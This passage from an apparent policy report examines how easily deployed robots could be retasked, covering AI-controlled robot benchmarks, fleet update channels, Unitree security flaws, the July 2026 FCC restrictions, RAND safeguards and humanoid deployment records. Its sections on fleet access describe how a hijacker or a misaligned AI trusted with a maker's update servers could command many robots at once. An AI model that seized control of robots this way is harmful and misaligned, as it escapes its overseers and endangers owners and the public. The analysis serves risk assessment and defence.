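In other experiments, a general model decides what the robot should do, and different software produces the movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models this way at the research company Andon Labs. The models had to use a robot to make household deliveries, such as passing the butter when asked. The test left out fine control of arms and hands, so a clumsy gripper couldn't explain the failures. People who steered the same robot in the same way did better than the models.

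By July 2026, newer models had improved, but their performance depended heavily on how they could control the robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the same simulated kitchen tasks with different kinds of control. When the models directed each movement of the robot's hand, the best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed only 5.5% of the tasks. On a subset of ten tasks, a simple pointing tool that identified objects and gave their distance raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%.

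The models did far better when they supervised a VLA called MolmoAct and could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. On 40 familiar tasks, however, MolmoAct did worse with any of the models supervising it than it did alone. With Mythos Preview, this was because the model kept overriding good movements. Berman and colleagues then added three tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do. Mythos Preview was the only model to complete a significant share of these trials. The three new tasks are the better guide to retasking, because a hijacker would need a general model most when the robot's usual policy couldn't do the task.

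Humanoids were much harder to control. None of the models got a simulated Unitree G1 to stand up from the floor, whether they commanded its motors directly or wrote a program to do so. Commanding the motors in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but the models could make only one every few seconds. Berman and colleagues conclude that current models can't control a humanoid without an existing policy for its movements.

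*CaP-X* (2026) found a similar dependence on existing software when 12 AI models wrote programs to control robots. The models succeeded more often when they could use convenient functions people had already written than when they had to start from basic commands. But with a better framework around the model, and no extra training, the researchers reached nearly human reliability on several tasks, including some on real robots.

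GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 real-room trials, which shows how quickly the results for slow arm work have gone out of date. Astra had the help of a virtual gripper, so the improvement over July's models doesn't come from the model alone. Balancing a humanoid is a different problem because the model has to be fast as well as capable.

A model that rarely succeeds could still help to teach a robot, because the Carnegie Mellon method needs only one successful recording to begin. At a success rate of 5.5%, a model succeeds about once in 18 attempts, and Berman and colleagues suggest that such attempts could supply training data. But that rate is an average across tasks, some of which the models never complete, and a clumsy success may be a bad example to copy. Where the approach works, nobody has to steer the robot through a demonstration.

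Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT, expects general models to spread robot skills faster than specialised policies have. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes how a model in the cloud could control a robot without new sensors, motors or onboard computers. The model would need only the robot's sensor readings and a way to send commands. The same model could control a factory arm or a car. Isola accepts that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, and that slow responses and unreliability remain problems.

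### Moving a conventional arm

Rivière and Denain give the example of a Fanuc arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Switching such an arm to a different kind of work usually requires a new gripper and fixtures that hold each part in a known position. Someone then has to program and test the new movements and assess whether the changed work cell is safe for people nearby.

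The time and cost depend on how much of this is necessary. If an arm that stacks boxes has to handle a slightly larger box, a technician may only have to change some numbers in its program. If an arm has to switch from welding to packing, the factory may have to replace nearly everything except the arm. An owner might instead buy another specialised machine. Rivière and Denain estimate that Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, costs $300,000 to $500,000.

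| Case | What people had to supply | Time or data for the new job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowshik and colleagues, simulation | One demonstration per task | Practice in simulation | 33.5% success before practice, 91.2% after |
| Kowshik and colleagues, real robot | One demonstration per task, resets | 5 to 6 hours, 350 attempts | 27% to 80% on one task, 40% to 67% on the other |
| Dong and colleagues | A pretrained VLA and a practice set-up | 19.1 minutes of practice data on average | 30 successes in 30 trials on each task |
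| TRI LBM Team, simulation | Demonstrations of each task | Less than 30% of the data a single-task policy needs | Equal to the single-task policy, but low success on hard tasks |
| Physical Intelligence's Robot Olympics | Recordings of each task | Under 9 hours of data for most tasks | About 52% success |
| Ilie and colleagues, Opus 4.7 | A connected laptop and approval of commands | Under 10 minutes for four programming tasks | All four done, but no ball fetched |
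| Conventional arm, same tool | A changed program and a check of the cell | Short if the parts and layout stay similar | Dependable while parts arrive in the same place |
| Conventional arm, new kind of work | A new tool, fixtures, program and safety assessment | Depends on how much of the cell changes | Dependable while parts arrive in the same place |

Robots that learn their tasks have a clear advantage in jobs that need no new equipment. They can adjust to a part that lies a little out of place, so they often don't need a fixture. The advantage shrinks for precise work, because a robot that fails when an object moves 10 cm may need a fixture too. Rivière and Denain think conventional automation will outperform a robot that has learned only one task and can't transfer the skill.

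An honest owner would also have to assess the safety of a humanoid in its new job, which could take much longer than the 19 minutes of practice. A humanoid's movements are harder to predict than a welding arm's. A hijacker could skip the safety assessment for either machine, but would still have to make a new gripper for the welding arm.

A robot that has learned the job may also do it slowly. Rivière and Denain report that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, although they might work 20 hours a day. A robot that did so every day would work 3.5 times as many hours as a person on a 40-hour week. It would therefore do the work of about 0.35 to 1.2 people, before accounting for failures.

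### Copying a skill to other robots

Robots of the same type can run the same weights, so nobody has to repeat the demonstration for each one. The six hours of practice at Carnegie Mellon, spread over 1,000 robots, would come to about 22 seconds per robot. On the real robot, Kowshik and colleagues left most of π0.5 unchanged and trained only a small set of added numbers and the correction network, so an update could be a small file that doesn't include the whole model.

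Copying a welding program has been possible for decades, and a car plant can run the same program on several identical arms, but each copy needs the same tool and carefully placed parts. A copy of a humanoid's policy needs only the robot and the objects the job involves, provided the policy can cope with small differences between locations.

Even robots of the same model differ slightly. A camera may point a degree too low, or a worn joint may stop a little short. The Robot Report warns that a policy "does not travel on its own", because each robot's controller and mechanics turn the policy's output into motion. It describes a legged robot whose code made the left turn an exact mirror image of the right turn. On the left turn, the legs dragged and lost contact with the ground because they were in different positions and carried the weight differently.

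The TRI LBM Team came closest to testing how well a skill works after such a move. It changed the robot station in some real-world trials and the objects in others. Success rates fell on most tasks with these changes, but the fine-tuned models held up better than the single-task policies. π0.7's success at folding shirts on arms that had never been used for laundry suggests that a broadly trained model can handle a much larger change, to a different robot body. The results from Carnegie Mellon are less encouraging, because a policy that loses about a quarter of its successes when an object moves 5 cm might also fail more often if a camera is badly aligned.

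None of these groups taught a job to one humanoid, copied the policy to a hundred others, and measured how well they did it. If the copies did turn out worse, each robot could practise briefly on its own body. At 19.1 minutes each, 1,000 robots practising at the same time could finish within 20 minutes, but resetting the objects for all of them would take people about 318 hours of work. It might take less work to train the original policy on several robots with slightly different cameras and wear, so that it learned to handle those differences before being copied.

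## Who can give the robots new orders

Copying a skill to a thousand robots requires access to all of them. The formula for retaskable capacity represents this access as c, the share of working robots that a new controller can command. The value of c depends on how orders normally reach the robots, because a hijacker would probably use the same channels as the owner and the maker.

### Four routes to a fleet

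A robot can take orders from its onboard software, the maker's cloud service, the fleet software at its site, or a person steering it remotely. Companies can combine these sources.

| Route | What someone in control of it could change | How many robots at once |
|---|---|---|
| Computer inside the robot | Anything that the robot's software decides | One |
| Maker's cloud service | Software and model weights, through updates | Potentially every connected robot of that model |
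| Site's fleet software | Which jobs the robots do, and in what order | Every robot at the site, or at all of one customer's sites |
| Remote operator's link | The robot's movements, while the link lasts | About one per human operator, perhaps many for an AI |

The maker's cloud service has the widest reach. Suppose 100,000 robots of one model are spread evenly across 500 sites. An attacker who takes over one site's fleet software commands 200 of them, while one who can send updates in the maker's name may command nearly all of them, including those whose owners take great care over security. A maker can digitally sign each update so that robots accept only genuine ones, but this doesn't help if the attacker works for the maker or has stolen its signing key. A company that supplies one AI model to several makers might reach even more robots.

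Fleet software assigns jobs, such as which bins to carry and where, and can normally assign only work that the robots already do. It can assign a wider range of work to a robot with a VLA if it can pass on any written instruction. A remote human operator can attempt almost any job the robot's body allows, but can steer only about one robot at a time. An AI that took over the operators' links could steer many robots at once, much as Isola imagines a cloud model doing for its legitimate users.

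A misaligned AI would already have the widest access available, without breaking in, if a robot maker had let it write the robots' software and run the update servers. This is close to Karnofsky's scenario, in which companies put AI in charge because it is profitable.

### Robots that carry their own model

Some robots may send their camera images to a model in the cloud and receive movements or subtasks in return. Whoever runs that model can change what all these robots do without installing anything on them. A robot's owner can stop its work by cutting the connection.

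If each robot carries its own model, a hijacker has to send it new instructions or install new software on it. That takes more access, but the robot can then continue the new job offline. Working offline keeps a warehouse running during an internet failure, but it would also let captured robots keep running after their owner disconnected them.

In a split design, where the planner runs in the cloud and the movement software runs onboard, a disconnected robot might finish picking up a cup and then have no next task. An owner worried about the maker's access could block all updates once the robots work well, but that would also leave any security flaws unpatched.

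### What security researchers have found

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found ways for outsiders to control or spy on commercial robots. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's guide to new US restrictions, describes three cases that US officials cited. In April 2025, a report identified a possible pre-installed back door in foreign-made four-legged robots that gave outsiders full control and access to the cameras. In September 2025, researchers published a flaw in Unitree robots that let an attacker take over one robot and look for others nearby. This raised the possibility of a "humanoid botnet", in which each captured robot helps to capture more. In early 2026, a flaw exposed live video, sound and floor plans from thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000.

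Researchers also found that Unitree's humanoids were sending data to China every five minutes, according to Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*. Unitree responded on LinkedIn on 29 September 2025, acknowledging that users had found "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues" and saying it had started work on them immediately and completed most of the fixes. Two of the researchers, Makris and Finisterre, were dissatisfied with how the company had dealt with them. Makris, who had earlier found a back door in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, asked whether the company was adding such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and considered both equally bad.

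Whether a back door was left by accident or on purpose matters to the robot's owner. A careless maker can fix its mistakes and has a commercial reason to do so, but a maker that wanted secret access could close one back door and open another in the next update.

These findings show that c can be large, but they provide no evidence about the other terms in the formula. The intruder who got into the household robots obtained only pictures, sound and maps. Nobody in these cases captured a fleet and put it to work on a new job. *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* (Paganini, 2026) notes that US officials named no confirmed campaign of attacks on robots in use.

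The findings are also a poor guide to which makers are safest. Researchers use Unitree's G1 more often than any other humanoid, according to Alden's essay *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. More people therefore have the chance to find its flaws. A humanoid that its maker lends only to a few factories may have just as many flaws that nobody outside the company has looked for.

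### The American restrictions of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added new foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List, a register of equipment that officials consider an unacceptable risk to national security. New models of listed equipment can't get FCC authorisation, which most electronic devices need before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States.

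The FCC can't add equipment on its own initiative. It acted on a determination from a group of government agencies that the White House had convened. The agencies warned that "malign actors" could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or help foreign intelligence services, or could "remotely commandeer the robots" (quoted in an FCC fact sheet, 2026).

Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) gives the full definition of an "advanced robotic device". The device moves on the ground and works at a distance from its human operator, following commands, sensor data or both. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a wired or wireless connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection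 or remote operation. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and the definition explicitly includes AI model weights, so a maker can't avoid the restrictions by moving the robot's model to the cloud.

The definition excludes fixed industrial robots, drones, connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, underwater vehicles and certain medical devices. It includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers that meet its conditions. In August, the FCC added that automated carts may count even if they follow predefined paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

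The restrictions therefore match retaskable capacity poorly. They may cover a cart that can only follow a painted line, but they don't cover an arm bolted to the floor, even if it has a camera, an all-purpose gripper and a general AI model that could let it do new work. The definition fits the risk of spying and sabotage better, since any connected machine that moves around a building can collect information or get in the way.

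A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the required share rises to 75% in 2029 and that parts from allied countries don't count towards it. The owner's nationality makes no difference, so an American company's humanoid is on the list if a factory abroad assembles it, and a Chinese company's humanoid could stay off the list if it met the test. Where the software was written doesn't affect the result either, although software determines whose orders a robot follows.

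### Robots already approved

Customers can keep using existing robots, and companies can continue to import and sell any model that the FCC had already authorised. Alden notes that the authorised models include the Unitree G1. Researchers can import up to 4,000 units of a new model for testing and development, though the FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40.

Under rules in force since December 2025, companies can't modify equipment on the Covered List, even with a security patch. On the day of the listing, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted that ban for software and firmware updates to robots already authorised. Makers can keep fixing flaws and maintaining the robots' compatibility with other systems until at least 1 January 2029.

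Hardware changes still need separate permission, which the FCC first granted for a robotics product in October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

The waiver shows why it is hard to limit a maker's access: an update that fixes a flaw arrives by the same route as one that could give the robot a new controller. By allowing updates, the FCC reduced the danger from outside attackers but left foreign makers with the access that worried the agencies. Blocking updates would have limited that access but left thousands of robots with published flaws vulnerable. Owners will face that vulnerability if the waiver lapses in 2029 without a replacement. The FCC has already extended similar waivers for drones and routers.

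### How much the determination proves

The determination is an official judgement that someone could take over these robots and that the consequences could be serious. It carries some weight because national security agencies were willing to disrupt a growing market over it. But the cited incidents that law firms describe were already public, so it adds little new evidence about how often robots are vulnerable or what someone could do with a hijacked one.

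The passages of the determination quoted in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) attribute the danger to malign actors and foreign intelligence services, and don't mention an AI acting on its own behalf. Sidley reports that the determination opens with the government's AI Action Plan, which treats robotics as essential to national security and AI as a field in which the United States should lead. The determination therefore officially supports one step in RAND's argument, that outsiders could seize robots remotely, but not the further claim that a misaligned AI might do so.

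The restrictions also serve industrial policy. A foreign-made robot can escape them if the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) grants its maker a Conditional Approval. Applicants must disclose their owners, the origin of every component and who is responsible for software updates. They must also submit a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States, including hiring, investment and factory space. K&L Gates thinks these requirements suggest a bargain over manufacturing more than a technical security audit. Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026) reports that the first approvals, on 9 September 2026, went to four Husqvarna lawn mowers.

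Moving a factory to Ohio may reduce a foreign government's power over the company, which is what many supporters care about, but it doesn't fix flaws in the software. Robert Little, a robotics adviser interviewed in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), says the administration seems to believe that the risk goes beyond any single company because the Chinese government has authority over companies operating in China. Alden adds that a maker could withhold updates or switch robots off remotely, so a law that only kept the robots' data in the United States would not be enough. These concerns would remain even if Unitree fixed every known flaw, because they are about access that the maker is supposed to have.

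Alden supports the restrictions and welcomes their economic purpose of creating demand for an "American Unitree". Because the restrictions cover every foreign country, Alden infers that the Department of War had industrial policy in mind. Another supporter, Evan Beard, runs Standard Bots, an American robot manufacturer that had lobbied for such a measure.

### China's response and the critics

On 30 July, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the restrictions "a typical act of market distortion and unilateral bullying", according to CCPIT's *China opposes US over import ban* (2026). The ministry argued that the FCC was suppressing Chinese companies while claiming not to discriminate between countries. It urged Washington to withdraw the measures, and Reuters reported its warning that China would "resolutely retaliate" if the United States insisted on acting alone.

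American critics of the restrictions mostly worry about harm to American robotics. Georg Stieler, a consultant whom Demaitre quotes, expects the restrictions to slow research by cutting start-ups and laboratories off from future low-cost Chinese robots before Western companies offer comparable ones. American makers would still depend on components from China, which refines more than 90% of the rare earths used in motor magnets. As a warning, Stieler points to consumer drones, where the United States still has no competitive mass-market producer after years of restrictions on the Chinese maker DJI.

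Rueben Scriven, of the research firm Interact Analysis, doubts that the restrictions will hurt Chinese humanoid makers much in the short term, because most of them haven't entered the American market. This also limits the immediate gain in security, because the restrictions stop few Americans from buying a robot that someone could hijack. Alden argues that the restrictions are meant to come early, because replacing millions of robots later would cost far more.

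In June 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a more targeted bill, the GUARD Act, which would require security agencies to review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Safeguards that would apply to any maker

In their proposals from RAND, Vermeer and colleagues put less emphasis on where a robot comes from. They propose safeguards that would limit who can command a robot and what those people can have it do, although they also want the United States to resist Chinese dominance of the industry.

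One proposal is that robots should accept software updates only while at rest and connected by cable to an authorised charging station. An intruder could not then replace the software of robots at work, and a faulty update could not make a robot fail in the middle of a job. The robots would lose little usefulness, because they have to charge anyway and an urgent patch would wait only until they did. But they could still install an unsafe update while charging. If an attacker corrupted an update at the maker, robots that run for two hours on a charge could all install it the same day. Once owners heard of the problem, they could at least block the update simply by disconnecting the charging stations from the network.

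Vermeer and colleagues also suggest banning wireless reception except from authorised sources. Each robot would keep an encrypted channel through which an approved person could steer it away from danger, as air traffic controllers direct pilots, even after a malfunction or a hijacking. These measures would add to the cost. A robot that relies on a cloud model couldn't work unless the authorities approved that connection, and every approved connection gives hijackers another possible way in. The emergency channel would also be valuable to a hijacker, particularly if one control centre could use it to override robots at many sites.

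Two further proposals would restrict AI directly. Regulators could keep AGI out of the software that controls robots and allow only narrower AI, and they could forbid AGI to write or install that software without human supervision. The second rule addresses an AI that already works for the maker, provided that the supervisors understand what they are approving. If the first rule were broad enough to cover general models such as GPT-6 Astra, owners would lose much of the recent progress on handling unfamiliar tasks and recovering from mistakes.

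The most radical idea is to apply the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, which says that a system should have only the functions its job requires. A robot that moves shelves would have no hands, and one that cleans floors would have no more strength, sensors or computing power than cleaning takes. Regulators would expect makers to justify anything extra. This would help even after a successful break-in, because the attacker would control less capable robots.

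Hardware limits would be harder to undo than software limits, such as fine-tuning a robot for a single job, because a hijacker can install a broader model remotely but can't add fingers that way. But least functionality removes the versatility that makers of general-purpose robots are selling, and companies might lose the savings from building one design in large numbers.

Vermeer and colleagues would vary restrictions on robots by setting. They would allow a robot vacuum cleaner in most homes and offices with few rules, but keep it out of a military command centre, where the risk of spying far outweighs the labour saved. They expect enforcement to be difficult because a maker might follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check so many machines.

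The American restrictions don't require these safeguards. The FCC's waiver allows updates without requiring that they be sent by cable, and a robot updated only by cable would probably still meet the definition, because a wired connection counts. A maker could also avoid the list by building its robots in the United States from mostly American parts, without changing who can send them orders.

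## What deployed humanoids do and how many there are

Makers have shipped tens of thousands of humanoids since the start of 2025, but only a few workplaces have published any record of what their robots do. Sellers (2026) points out in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that the robots at the best-known American sites did one task in one controlled area. The companies involved choose which numbers to release and usually leave out the ones a buyer would most want.

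### Loading parts at BMW

Figure's robots, the Figure 02 model, loaded sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months. Sellers reports that they loaded more than 90,000 parts and helped build more than 30,000 X3 cars, or about three parts per car. That is about 375 parts a day over the roughly 240 weekdays in 11 months.

Figure then retired the robots. BMW is now testing another maker's humanoid, Hexagon Robotics' AEON, at its Leipzig plant. Michael Nikolaides, who heads BMW's production network, said Spartanburg had shown that a humanoid could operate "in an existing automotive manufacturing environment". BMW describes humanoids as a supplement to its existing automation. Published accounts describe no second job for the Figure 02s, so we can't tell from them how long teaching the robots one would have taken.

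### Moving totes at GXO

GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, has used Agility's Digit for longer than BMW used Figure's robots. It began a pilot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental agreement in June 2024. At its warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic totes off wheeled mobile robots and puts them on conveyors, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes. The mobile robots and conveyors were already automated, and Digit does the transfer between them, with Agility's fleet software, Arc, coordinating each handover.

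The Digit robots at the site moved their 100,000th tote during 2025, according to The Robot Report. If the count began with the June 2024 agreement and they reached that total only at the end of 2025, they moved about 250 totes per weekday combined. The rate was higher if they reached it earlier in the year. A person moving one tote a minute would move 250 in a little over four hours.

GXO was still quoting the 100,000 figure in October 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), a review of the public record by an investment fund, notes that Agility's slides list three robots at GXO. Nobody has published how many totes each robot moves per hour, how much of the time the robots are out of service, or how often a person has to help. Agility reports about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task", which excludes time a robot spends waiting or broken.

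Digit has not yet paid for itself at GXO, according to the company's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, who said he expected a return on its humanoids in a couple of years. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that Digit will nevertheless start work in North Carolina and Tennessee in early 2027. A repeat order from a customer that has watched the robots for three years is better evidence of their usefulness than a maker's video, although a company may also place such an order to learn about a technology before it pays off.

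### Feeding a washing machine at Schaeffler

Schaeffler, a German maker of car and industrial parts, has a Digit robot at its factory in Cheraw, South Carolina. It has loaded and unloaded a parts-washing machine since the beginning of 2025, according to Schaeffler's *Welcome aboard Robo*. A Wall Street Journal reporter who went to watch described Digit picking up a 25-pound basket of bearing components that had come from a stamping press, carrying it to a conveyor and returning for the next one about a minute later. It does this for eight hours a day, according to the article, part of which is reproduced in an online forum post, *Humanoid robots, again*.

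Digit can't yet detect people, so safety rules keep it inside a plexiglass enclosure. Futurism's *Call The Sitter* recounts from the same article that a contractor from Agility watches it work. This is the clearest account of human help at any of the sites. In a regulatory filing that Sellers cites, Agility said Digit had moved about 25,000 totes at Schaeffler facilities with roughly 98% operational accuracy. At one basket a minute, Digit would handle 480 in a shift, and a 2% error rate would mean nine or ten mistakes, which may be why someone needs to be there.

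The total of 25,000 is surprisingly small, since a single robot at that pace would reach it in 52 shifts and Digit had been at Cheraw for well over a year when Agility made the filing. Either the robots ran much less than the Journal's description suggests, or the filing counts only part of their work. Schaeffler and Agility also give different robot counts. Nexithon Technologies found that Schaeffler twice gave the number in its American plants as three, while Agility's slides list eight.

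### What Agility's accounts add

Agility had to publish its accounts when it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, which Figure and most other American rivals have not done. In its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Agility reported more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites, according to Crowe (2026), *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*. Nexithon Technologies describes the nine as "committed" facilities, so the robots may have hardly started work at some of them.

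Digit's 65,000 hours equal about 32 years of full-time work by one person, at 2,000 hours a year. Agility says Digit has been in commercial use for nearly three years, so the total is equivalent to an average of about 11 robots working a person's full-time hours. This is consistent with the small numbers at individual customers. Toyota's Canadian factories, for example, had contracted for seven Digits and were installing three in April 2026. If each robot did half as much per hour as a person, Digit would have done about 16 person-years of labour in all its commercial use.

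Agility's revenue is also small. The company took in $1.8 million in 2025 and only $174,362 in the first half of 2026. It plans to charge about $8,500 a month for its next model, Digit 5, and at that price the half-year's revenue would equal six months' rent for three or four robots. Existing customers may pay less, so revenue is only a rough guide to how many robots are working, but it is too small to suggest a large fleet missing from the site records.

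### Whether any robot changed jobs

None of the published records for BMW, GXO or Schaeffler describes a robot that moved from one job to another. GXO is the most telling case because, when it signed the 2024 agreement with Agility, the two companies planned to "continue to explore additional use cases" (Robotics 24/7, *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics*). More than two years later, accounts of Flowery Branch still describe the same work with totes.

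A customer may simply have had enough totes to keep three robots busy. But the way Agility prepares Digit for a job suggests that switching the robot to another job would take real effort. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* describes combining conventional control software with demonstrations by teleoperators, then training a policy and refining it through reinforcement learning and simulation. Agility's engineers can do that for one customer after another, but it takes far more work than a supervisor typing an instruction.

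Digit's customers use it for machine tending (loading and unloading a machine) and sorting as well as moving totes, according to The Robot Report. The same design can therefore learn several jobs, though no individual robot is known to have switched between them. All of these jobs involve picking up a container or part and putting it somewhere else. Digit's makers set out to build a machine for this work rather than a copy of a person, and O'Brien (2026), in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, describes its hands as more like grippers or claws. With a new controller, Digit could carry other boxes, but it would have difficulty wiring a socket.

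Another of GXO's suppliers, Apptronik, provides the best hint of wider ability. The two companies have tested its Apollo humanoid on more than 50 logistics tasks at a site that Apptronik runs, Nexithon Technologies reports. In trials that included kitting (gathering the items for an order or assembly), Apollo reached 96% of the human baseline for efficiency, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026), a Taiwanese business report. These tests are the closest thing to retasking in the commercial record, but they took place on the maker's premises, and the companies haven't published how long each task took to prepare. GXO has agreed to take Apollo robots in quantity only if they first meet productivity and safety targets, as Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) also reports.

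### Factory lines in China

Chinese factories take far more humanoids than American factories do, but there are fewer detailed records of the robots' work there. The most precise record is of the G2, a robot that Nexithon Technologies credits to a company named PIABOT. In an eight-hour trial on seat-belt components, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error, and the time per component fell from 18 seconds to 12.9.

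This run of 2,283 successes in a row is much better than anything published about Digit. If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.13%. At 98% accuracy, Digit would have made about 46 mistakes over the same number of attempts. But the trial lasted one shift, and a robot can most easily be reliable on a line where every component arrives in the same position. A conventional arm with the right gripper might do equally well there.

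AgiBot has deployed groups of its industrial robot, also called the G2, at two manufacturers. Longcheer uses them on consumer electronics lines and Joyson uses them on car-parts lines, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). One design therefore serves two industries, as Digit does. The record includes no case of a robot moving quickly from the electronics line to useful work on the car-parts line, and no figure for how long such a move would take.

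Other work is just as narrow. Aitu, a Chinese company, has robots for sewing factories that separate pieces of fabric with 97% success. It expects them to pay for themselves in 18 months, a much faster return than GXO's. With a return like that, a humanoid can be a sensible purchase even if it never changes jobs, but then its owner won't learn how easily it could be given a new one.

### Tesla's robots in the autumn of 2026

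Tesla is building humanoids much faster than Agility, mostly for its own use. Output rose from a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which cites the technology news site The Information. By the published counts, Tesla was then making more humanoids in a week than Agility had placed with all its customers.

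Most of them are for testing, training and data collection. Some work in Tesla's factories, but they are supervised, kept in tightly controlled areas and programmed for specific tasks. Tesla has done more than any other company to promote the all-purpose humanoid, but its working robots are so far closer to a welding arm than to a machine that takes up any job on request.

Robots that collect data may do more varied tasks than factory robots. To record many kinds of movement, a robot might fold a box in the morning and sort parts in the afternoon, probably with a person steering it or showing it what to do. That would be retasking of a sort, but it depends on human labour and produces recordings instead of finished work.

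Hands are the main hardware problem. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports trouble with the robot's intricate hands and the automated production-line equipment. Lambert adds that the hands are fragile, parts arrive at assembly misaligned, and suppliers can't maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla does not plan to sell the third-version robots it is building now. The commercial version must pass stricter durability tests before it goes on sale.

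Shulman predicted this in 2023, when he identified hands as the scarcest part of a robot. It also supports Lee's doubts about robot bodies more than Cotra's view that software is the limit, though Lambert reports that Tesla is struggling with both. A humanoid with a broken hand can still walk and send video, but loses most of its value as labour. A hijacker with several thousand humanoids would need a supply of new hands within weeks.

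On Tesla's third-quarter investor call on 21 October, Elon Musk said the company had started "early production" of humanoids in Fremont, California, and had installed the "vast majority" of its production line (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). He expected output to grow slowly at first and sales to other companies to begin around the end of 2027.

For now, Tesla builds nearly all the Optimus robots, owns them, writes their software and keeps them in its own buildings. If it made 300 a week from August to the end of November, it would have added about 5,000. Few other humanoids are so concentrated. An intruder at GXO, for example, would gain control of only three. An intruder in Tesla's systems, or a misaligned AI that Tesla had trusted with those systems, might be able to command a large share of the Optimus robots at once.

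### How many humanoids there are

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two. The lowest is 19,100 worldwide, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global (SAG), reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The market research company IDC puts the total at nearly 25,000, up from about 18,500 in all of 2025. Two Chinese industry groups give even higher figures. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports the estimate from the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the one from a committee of 100 industry figures.

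| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Shipments worldwide, all of 2025 | About 18,500 |
| SAG | Shipments worldwide, first half of 2026 | About 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Shipments worldwide, first half of 2026 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Shipments worldwide, first half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers, first half of 2026 | Over 30,000 |
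| Committee of 100 | Shipments from China, first half of 2026 | Over 40,000 |

The totals differ partly because the research firms disagree about individual makers. For AgiBot, SAG counts about 8,400 robots, IDC just over 8,600 and Counterpoint 9,700. For Unitree, SAG counts about 5,900 and Counterpoint more than 7,000. These two makers account for most of the difference between SAG's total and Counterpoint's. Makers also dispute the counts. IDC ranked AgiBot first for 2025 with about 5,200 robots, but Unitree then announced that it had shipped more than 5,500, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

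IDC's higher total has a different cause. Its figure for AgiBot is close to SAG's, so almost all of its extra 6,000 robots must come from other makers. IDC may include more small firms or more kinds of robot. According to IT之家's Chinese technology report *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), IDC's latest count includes small, cheap humanoids that people buy online as companions or to teach their children.

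A count that treats every humanoid as one unit will overstate how many suit a typical job, because some are too small. Only about 1,300 of the 5,200 robots that IDC credited to AgiBot in 2025 were full-size. A humanoid the height of a child may be a good research machine, but it can't reach a high shelf or lift 25-pound baskets for eight hours.

### Why one firm finds 30% at work and another 70%

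IDC and SAG seem to disagree even more about what the robots do. According to IT之家, IDC found that 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, performances and displays, and government centres that collect training data. That share was 83.8% in 2025. The rest, about 16% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, went to what Sellers calls real-world work, which includes factories, logistics, shops and tourism. SAG puts more than 70% of shipments in "industrial and commercial applications".

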